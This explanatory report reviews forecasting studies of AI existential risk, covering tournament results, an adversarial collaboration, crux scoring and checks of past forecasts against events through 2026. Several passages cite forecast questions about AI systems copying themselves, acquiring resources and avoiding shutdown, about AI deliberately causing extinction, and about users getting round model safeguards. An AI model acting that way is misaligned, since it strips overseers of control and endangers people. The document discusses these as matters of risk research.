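The superforecasters may also have known too little. In Field's survey, the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried. But if ignorance was keeping the superforecasters' estimates down, months of discussion with experts should have raised them at least a little. McCluskey would answer that the experts he met knew no more about AI risk than he did, and that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only a small part of the tournament.

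Pride may also have played a part. People find it hard to back down in front of others, and after the first stage participants could see one another's forecasts and reasons. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of the 2023 report with the 2025 article, quotes Karger and his co-authors as saying that not keeping participants anonymous throughout may have been a mistake. They suggest anonymous judgments at every stage next time. This might make little difference if most usernames already hid people's identities, but a future tournament could easily test it by making only some teams anonymous.

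Independent reviewers have also examined the study, starting with The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). According to *Deep Analysis*, the reviewers asked whether the dropouts had biased the results and whether the list of earlier estimates had influenced people's answers. One participant, who put the chance of AI extinction at 22%, suspected that the list had. He thought many people took Toby Ord's 10%, which was on the list, as the extreme position and didn't want to go above it. If he is right, the list held down the highest estimates, and the experts and superforecasters may have disagreed even more than their medians show.

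The reviewers also thought the published confidence intervals understated the uncertainty. The intervals measure only how much a group's median might change with a different sample of similar people, not how far that median might be from the truth. Clancy called the forecasts the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophe but added that this didn't make them correct.

The tournament ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute contacted a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of the more powerful GPT-4, and most of them kept their estimates. On Metaculus, by contrast, the estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% between the summer of 2022 and July 2023, according to Astral Codex Ten. The tournament's participants may have had less reason to change their estimates, because most of them already expected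 AGI before 2100, and news that it might come sooner would not have changed their minds about what it would do.

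## What a longer attempt to find the source of the disagreement showed

Critics of the 2022 tournament said its participants had too many questions to answer and never properly heard the other side. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people, more support and AI as the only topic. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find what evidence would settle their dispute.

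Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. In the tournament, they had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their reasons well. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the chance at 10% or more. The organisers found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community.

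The project lasted eight weeks. The skeptics first read a series of essays on AI risk, and most of them later questioned specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government agency and Open Philanthropy. Everyone debated on a forum and, every two weeks, had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

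The table shows their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. "Existential catastrophe" again means extinction or an unrecoverable collapse.

| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small change in estimates had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said that regulators and the public had begun to take the danger more seriously, a change that happened outside the project in the months after GPT-4 came out.

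The organisers picked people who disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how much experts and superforecasters disagree in general. Nobody in the concerned group was recruited as a superforecaster, and only two of the skeptics were experts, so the study can't separate the effect of forecasting habits from that of specialist knowledge. But it can help explain why two well-informed groups still disagree, and Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible reasons.

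### Had they misunderstood each other?

To check whether the tournament's participants disagreed because they had not understood the other side's arguments, the organisers asked everyone at the end of the 2023 project for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups' answers mostly matched. Both listed the skeptics' best arguments as that extinction would take many unlikely steps, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. Both listed the concerned group's best arguments as that progress is fast, that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and that competition makes developers careless.

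A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study pointed out that the skeptics' description of the concerned group's case left out one of the group's arguments, that survival would also need many things to go right. This is the most direct reply to the skeptics' point about unlikely steps, so the skeptics may have understood the other side less well than the lists suggest.

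Samotsvety's forecasters, who had studied Carlsmith's report for weeks, were much more worried than the tournament's superforecasters. If longer study were the reason, 80 hours should have had some effect on the skeptics, but their median hardly moved. However, the organisers had chosen these skeptics partly for how well they defended low estimates, which probably made them harder to persuade than most superforecasters.

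Adversarial collaborations often do little to change participants' minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars surveyed said their beliefs had changed, while 41% said the answer was complicated.

### How to score a crux

If the two groups disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030, their forecasts should differ on some question about the next few years. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for such questions. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for about an hour's work each. For every question, people estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened.

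The first measure, value of information, is how much a person expects to learn from the answer to a question. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two estimates average 20%, as they must if she is consistent.

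The measure uses the logarithmic score. If Alice moves from an old estimate b to a new estimate a, and a is right, her expected gain is

D(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The value of the question is the average gain over both answers:

0.35 × D(28%, 20%) + 0.65 × D(15.7%, 20%) = 0.0045,

using logarithms to base 10. An oracle who told Alice whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217 on the same scale, so the question is worth about 2% of the oracle. That would make it one of the concerned group's better cruxes. A question is worth nothing if neither answer changes the estimate. In the study's data, published as the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a skeptic called Eve (all the names are aliases) gave a 3% chance of catastrophe whether or not AI played a part in most of the worst cyberattacks.

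The second measure, value of discrimination, is how much the answer to a question should reduce the disagreement between two people. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 40%. They agree that catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but they disagree about whether that growth will happen. Whether it happens is an almost perfect crux, because they will agree about the risk once they know.

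### Why the best question closed so little of the gap

The real cruxes were much weaker. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. This question, counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions, was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant.

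Rosenberg and colleagues ranked all the pairs by how much answering the question would narrow their disagreement. The middle pair was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, from the concerned group.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

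Blake gave a yes a 15% chance, and Yael gave it 31.5%. The measure combines these by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or 21.7 points, about one point less than before. (Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48, which doesn't match their inputs.) On the logarithmic scale, the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%.

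Yael and Blake would come closer to agreeing mainly because METR probably won't find these abilities, and Yael would then worry less. If METR did find them, the two would disagree more, because Yael's view would change much more than Blake's.

Yael expects the gap to stay at about 22.7 points, because her two possible estimates, weighted by her own odds, average to her current figure of 22.9%. The gap shrinks in the calculation only because Blake thinks a yes is less likely than she does. A question can close most of a gap only if two people agree about what an event would mean and disagree about whether it will happen, but Blake and Yael mostly disagree about what it would mean.

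Because their estimates are low, the skeptics also can't consistently expect to change them much. The forecast runs to 2100, so much of the relevant evidence will come after 2030.

People may also have imagined different events when they read the same question. If a question describes an AI system that avoided being switched off, a worried forecaster may picture it resisting a powerful government, while a skeptic may picture a test that a model barely passed, perhaps by renting a few extra servers. The two might give very different answers even if they would react in the same way to the same event.

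### What would change their minds

For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the probability of AI extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would say they had halved their estimates. The concerned group's question had no informational value for the median skeptic. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence, rather than simply copy their peers.

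The groups' other best cruxes hardly overlapped. The skeptics wanted to know about technologies that could kill everyone, and whether an AI system would swing an election on its own initiative. The concerned group cared more about safety research. If experts agreed on a theoretical solution for aligning AI with human intentions, the concerned group's median estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, while the skeptics' median wouldn't change.

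Some popular topics had no value to the median person in either group, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require testing of AI systems. Much faster growth mattered more, but participants disagreed about what it would mean. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the skeptics gave 2%. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no difference. Such growth could be a sign of dangerously powerful AI, or of AI that people had learned to control.

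These answers are fragile. One question concerned two AI disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. The concerned group's median chance of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37% after ten minutes' thought, but 17% when they spent about an hour on it. They also said new policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet several lowered them that spring because of political attention to AI. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 11 people in each group, only a few cruxes kept a clear place in the ranking.

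Most of the questions run until 2030, but at least one seems to have an answer already. It asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. Researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists, in November 2026, though a panel would still have to rule that the key pieces came from an AI system. The skeptics had put the chance of a yes at 20%, and the concerned group had put it at 10%. By the participants' own figures, a yes should change their risk forecasts little. The concerned group's median forecast was 20% if the answer was yes and about 24% if it was no, while the skeptics' was 0.12% and 0.10%.

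Another question was whether an AI system would forecast more accurately in 2030 than a team of ten superforecasters. The concerned group gave this a 33% chance and the skeptics 19%. Both figures now look low, since the best bots on Metaculus nearly tied with a team of professional forecasters in summer 2026. If an AI system did beat the superforecasters, the skeptics' median estimate of AI risk would rise only to 0.2%.

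### The next thousand years

The groups' long-range forecasts explain more of the disagreement. Both groups gave a probability of about 90% that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines what happens. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

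The skeptics gave reasons for expecting such a long delay. Some important jobs might still need people, as driving has for longer than many expected. Robots might improve more slowly than software, and an AI system would need a physical way to take control of resources. Society might decide not to use the technology widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being in wide use, and the median concerned participant gave 4%.

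At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, and a drop in people's average rating of their lives to below 4 out of 10.

| Median chance of at least one of these harms | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
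| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

The rows don't add up exactly because each is a separate median. Over the whole period the groups nearly agree, but the concerned group expects the danger this century and the skeptics expect most of it later. If the skeptics are right, people will have much more time to notice problems and fix them.

The groups' agreement about 3023 is weaker than it looks, because they may be thinking of different disasters. The skeptics gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would make life much worse by 2100, and the concerned group gave 2%. For AI deliberately causing extinction by then, the skeptics gave 0.02% and the concerned group 12%. Forecasts for 3023 also have no track record, and 30% and 40% may both just mean "quite possible".

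The argument that a few people would always survive explains only part of the gap. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the skeptics' median rose to 1%, but the concerned group's was 32%. Several skeptics still found their own estimates alarming, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Slow change, or the fate of other species

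The last explanation is that the groups see the world differently in ways that go beyond AI. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't measure this difference, and their evidence is mostly what people wrote and said during the project. But the explanation is relevant to whether forecasters should start from base rates, because both groups did and chose different ones.

The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Humanity has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, and new technologies take a long time to spread. The concerned group started from the fact that large mammals died out on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, reached them. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the skeptics applied this to the claim that AI would wipe out such a durable species, and the concerned group applied it to the claim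 that people would go on living safely beside something much smarter.

If slow change implies no risk and the fate of large mammals implies a 50% risk, the skeptics' 0.12% forecast corresponds to giving the mammal comparison a weight of about 0.24%, and the concerned group's 20% forecast corresponds to a weight of 40%. Advising both groups to start from a base rate would not settle their disagreement, because they would still have to decide how much weight to give each comparison.

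Historical evidence can still change people's estimates a little. One concerned participant had compared humanity's position with that of the other human species that died out after *Homo sapiens* appeared. This participant lowered their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding evidence that the record was less bleak than expected. Another concerned participant argued that conflicting reference classes "should at least cast doubt on extremely confident starting points". This argument applies more strongly to an estimate of 0.12% than to one of 20%.

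The groups also disagreed about how much an argument can prove without a demonstration, and the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suspected special pleading unless the group reasons the same way about other subjects. Another thought the difference came from the positions themselves, because a skeptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen.

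A third reader accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. If an argument fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't strong enough to be an exception. The reader added that safety researchers have a personal reason to believe in the danger, because it would make their work some of the most important in history.

The skeptics' refusal to change their estimates is some evidence against the concerned group's arguments, but it would be stronger evidence if the skeptics had been willing to update on theory alone. Many of them wanted to see dangerous abilities in real systems first, which discussion in 2023 could not have provided. If METR did find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, the median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold to 1%, still only a twentieth of the concerned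 group's final median.

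## Who has been more accurate about AI so far, and whether that tells us about 2100

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions had answers, so the Forecasting Research Institute could check both groups' forecasts against what happened. The questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on hard tests. Three covered MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. The fourth was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given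 to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI progressed faster than either group expected, but the experts were less surprised. They had given each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters' probability. All four depended on how quickly language models improved, so anyone who misjudged that in 2022 was likely to miss all of them. We therefore can't simply multiply the four ratios, which would give a factor of about 65 and strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. If we count the outcomes as a single surprise, they favour the experts by a factor of only two to four.

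On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost about $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts may expect new technology in general to advance quickly, which would explain why they were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

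Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

### "Nothing happens" and "the trend continues"

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change formula, but it didn't beat the trend formula.

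This result supports anchoring on history, since both formulas use only the past. But a forecaster still has to choose between them, and for AI they give very different answers. METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete with 80% success is a good example. When the LEAP panel began forecasting it in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had just reported that Kokotajlo now expected the figure to double every 4 months, instead of every 5.5 as he had thought before. Starting from 1.5 hours, the forecast for the end of 2026 would be:

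- 1.5 hours if nothing changes
- 4.3 hours if the figure doubles every 5.5 months
- 6.4 hours if it doubles every 4 months.

The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, which one model nearly reached before the survey closed. This forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, so the experts expected progress to continue, but more slowly than Kokotajlo did. Benjamin Todd, a panel member who has argued since early 2025 that AGI could arrive by 2030, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that his own forecast of 6 hours seemed on track in October.

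Anyone who extends a trend also has to decide which trend to use. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. Todd often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the new pace continued. He also misjudged the scale on which to extend the trend. Suppose the best score on a test rises from 2% to 4% in a year. Four years later, it will be 12% if it keeps rising by two points a year, or 64% if it keeps doubling.

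The no-change formula did well in the tournament partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who predicts every year that no country will use a nuclear weapon gets an almost perfect score until one does. The formula's success on such questions is therefore poor evidence that the risks are small. Trend extrapolation doesn't help much with extinction either, because no series of past AI disasters is long enough to extend. There are trends in what AI can do, but a forecaster has to judge separately how capability leads to harm.

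### Forecasts that came true years early

The LEAP panel made its first forecasts in 2025, and some already look much too slow. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked about FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of at least 90%, the level at which Murphy and colleagues consider the main part of the test saturated. According to Todd, who answered the same question, AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

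The panel also forecast whether, by 2040, AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. The median expert gave this a 60% chance. A quarter of the experts gave it more than 81%, and another quarter less than 30%.

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. He wrote its 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is valid and proves the right statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked it.

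The forecast's wording matters because Alpöge didn't work alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search and credits Anthropic's model Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. On any ordinary reading, that is substantial assistance. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also released a solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September.

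The experts' 60% was a reasonable forecast of whether this would happen, with a Brier score of 0.16, the same as Ben's for the rainy day. The timing was more surprising, because 60% spread evenly over fifteen years is only 4% a year. Other forecasts were further off. In AI Impacts' partly published December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

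Forecasters also underestimated how quickly people would start using and paying for AI. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But most expected little effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. The no-change formula has so far worked for the wider economy but not for mathematics.

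Todd ranks AI company leaders as the most accurate, although slightly too optimistic, followed by AI experts, with superforecasters and the public last. He suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to eighteen months. His ranking depends on a small number of questions he chose, most of them about the speed of AI progress. It is a reasonable summary of who was right about that speed, but weak evidence about anyone's judgment in general.

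Some forecasters expected too much. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, described AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario against events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described. At that rate, a year of predicted progress takes about eighteen months. They later raised the 65% estimate to about 75%.

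Even on AI benchmarks, forecasts have sometimes overestimated progress. One scenario had AI scoring 85% on a well-known programming test by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. In a separate survey, forecasters expected 88% on the same test by the end of 2025, and AI reached 81%.

### High test scores and beginners in a laboratory

Forecasters of biological risk thought serious harm would remain unlikely even if AI scored well on a relevant test. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, released by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters of the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert gave 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting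 laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had reached that level by April 2025.

By the experts' own figures, their mistake about capability led directly to a mistake about risk. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if AI matches the virologists can't consistently give AI more than a 20% chance of matching them. Since AI had already matched them, the experts should have raised their estimate fivefold. They also thought that precautions could undo most of such an increase. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting round their safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen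 customers and orders.

The non-profit Active Site then tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models from summer 2025, some without their usual safeguards. The novices had eight weeks and very little instruction to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict how many would finish all three (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

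| Share finishing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of the whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages represent only about five people in one group and four in the other. That is too few to rule out a modest benefit from AI, but the result was far below what most forecasters expected. This time people had overestimated AI, and the superforecasters came closest. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard it is for a beginner. This ranking is also uncertain because the groups of forecasters were so small. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the data, it held a little over three quarters of the time.

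Before seeing the results, this panel put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, even though o3 had already matched the virologists. If the earlier panel's conditional forecast had been a good guide, this panel's forecast should have been nearer 1.5%. The two studies defined an outbreak slightly differently, and some forecasters may not have known about o3. Still, the gap is a reason to be careful with people's predictions of how much a future event would change their minds.

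The experiment changed respondents' estimates only a little. Of the 65 who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and 9 raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said a future experiment in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it would raise their median to 0.7%.

A forecaster who underestimates AI's test scores may still overestimate the danger, because a model can outperform virologists on a test without making a beginner any better at growing cells. But the experiment tested models from mid-2025. The panel expected that if Active Site repeated it, only 7% of beginners with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The panel was assuming slow improvement, an assumption that proved wrong for mathematics.

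### Earlier dates in November 2026

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply towards the dates in its original scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of them all, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

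The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts mainly because of an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

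When something happens that was very unlikely according to a model, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly blame the model. But METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. At the bottom of that range, AI's own contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2, and the result would be much less surprising. Several simpler extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues also gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, although some rely on AI companies' own reports of how much AI helps them.

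They had shortened their timelines before. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again. Good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next, because their current forecast should already include any change they expect. Three moves in the same direction are only slight evidence that the group reacts too slowly.

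The LEAP panel moved the same way. Its members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice between summer 2025 and spring 2026, on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. On some measures, the superforecasters have also gone from expecting slower progress than the experts to expecting faster progress. The median superforecaster now expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert expects it by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters' underestimates in 2022 therefore don't show that their current forecasts are too slow.

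### From benchmarks to the end of the century

The correlations between forecasters' accuracy and their beliefs about the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So we can't use the accuracy scores to choose between the tournament's extinction forecasts.

A weak relationship between accuracy and fear of AI could still exist. With at most 169 people, chance can produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Most of the participants were also similarly accurate, which makes any relationship harder to detect. And the institute combined questions on very different subjects. Someone who expects all technology to change quickly would have done well on AI and badly on hydrogen, so the combined score could have hidden a link between accuracy about AI and fear of AI. But the scores so far give no reason to prefer either 0.38% or 3%.

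Very few people have scored forecasts made decades ahead. Tetlock and three colleagues scored predictions that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists were better at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time for borders, where expertise hadn't helped at shorter range. If AI follows this pattern, the experts' better forecasts of AI benchmarks are a modest reason to trust their longer-range forecasts too. But specialists in the spread of nuclear weapons can learn from many countries and several decades of history, which AI extinction lacks. Karger and colleagues wrote in 2022 that long-term debates tend to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh the competing claims.

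Even if the scores can't identify the better risk forecasters, people who underestimated AI's progress may need to raise their estimates of its danger. In the survey that followed the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070. If they were completely wrong to doubt that AGI would arrive by then, correcting that mistake alone would multiply their estimate by only about four.

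A larger correction to superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk is justified if the same assumption led to both those low estimates and their low forecasts of AI progress. Perhaps they underestimated AI because they generally assume that the world changes slowly. That assumption would also make them too confident that AI will spread gradually and that people will have time to fix what goes wrong. The results so far only partly support this. Slow change was a bad assumption for mathematics and programming, but a good one for economic growth, employment and novices' work in a laboratory. Harm on the scale of extinction would have to happen in the physical world, where the assumption has held up better. But AI that could do the work of top researchers might change the physical world much faster than today's systems do, and no forecast scored so far has tested that.

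The benchmark results would have a limited effect even on someone who thought that skill at forecasting AI capability carried over fully to forecasting risk. Suppose this person had trusted the two groups equally and so started at 1.7%, the average of 0.38% and the experts' 3%. If the benchmark results favour the experts by a factor of three, the experts' forecast now gets three quarters of the weight, and the average rises to 2.3%.

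More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, and the institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views on existential risk from the other participants. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about superintelligence for decades, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by a factor of nine if he does, but the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 if he doesn't, because they gave that outcome 99% and the experts 91%.

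## How far the gap depends on which experts are asked

According to a reader who cited the 2022 tournament's report, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement, so the gap between the two groups' median forecasts of extinction from AI might reflect the experts' specialist knowledge, or it might reflect that more of them were already worried about AI.

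### Who signed up in 2022

The organisers found their superforecasters through Good Judgment, which keeps a list of them. Nobody keeps a similar list of experts on human extinction, so the organisers contacted university departments, research laboratories and groups that study existential risk, and also accepted people who had heard about the tournament from blogs. One participant who joined that way says they were neither an academic nor a superforecaster.

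People who study existential risk for a living have usually decided that the risk is large enough to study. Few experts would commit to months of debate, and another reader suggested that those who did were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. If so, even the experts with no ties to effective altruism may have been more worried than their colleagues.

We can work out how worried the people who went to meetups would have to be to explain the whole gap. Suppose that nothing else mattered, so that attenders in both groups gave one typical estimate and everyone else gave another. If s is the share of attenders, A is their odds of extinction and B is everyone else's, a group's typical odds are the geometric mean:

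Aˢ × B¹⁻ˢ

Meetup attenders would have to give a probability of about 55%, and everyone else about 0.2%, to produce medians of 3% for the experts (42% of whom had attended) and 0.38% for the superforecasters (9%). The 55% is hard to believe, because the median in a 2026 survey of AI safety leaders was only 25%, even for a broader outcome. But the 42% covers experts on every risk, and only about 30 of the 80 specialised in AI. If 70% of those specialists had attended a meetup, the estimates would be 8% for attenders and 0.3% for everyone else, which is quite plausible. The calculation is rough, since it treats medians as geometric means, but the conclusion clearly depends on the background of about thirty people.

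Worry about AI can't explain the similar gap over nuclear war, but specialists in any kind of catastrophe may tend to think that kind likely.

Ties to a movement worried about AI also don't show that someone's estimate is wrong. A researcher who found the arguments about AI convincing and then went to a meetup to discuss them would count towards the 42% too.

### A broader panel

The LEAP panel is a better sample of expert opinion because the institute chose most of the experts on it for their prominence. Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts completed at least one of the panel's first three surveys: 119 people in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists.

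The institute invited the most-cited authors in computer science and researchers with top-rated papers at two leading conferences. The economists included people who had written well-known work on technology and members of a standing panel of prominent economists. In industry, the institute looked for people who had helped to build leading models and for engineers at well-funded companies. It picked policy researchers at random from 62 think tanks and programmes. Participants could also recommend others, and the institute asked them to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

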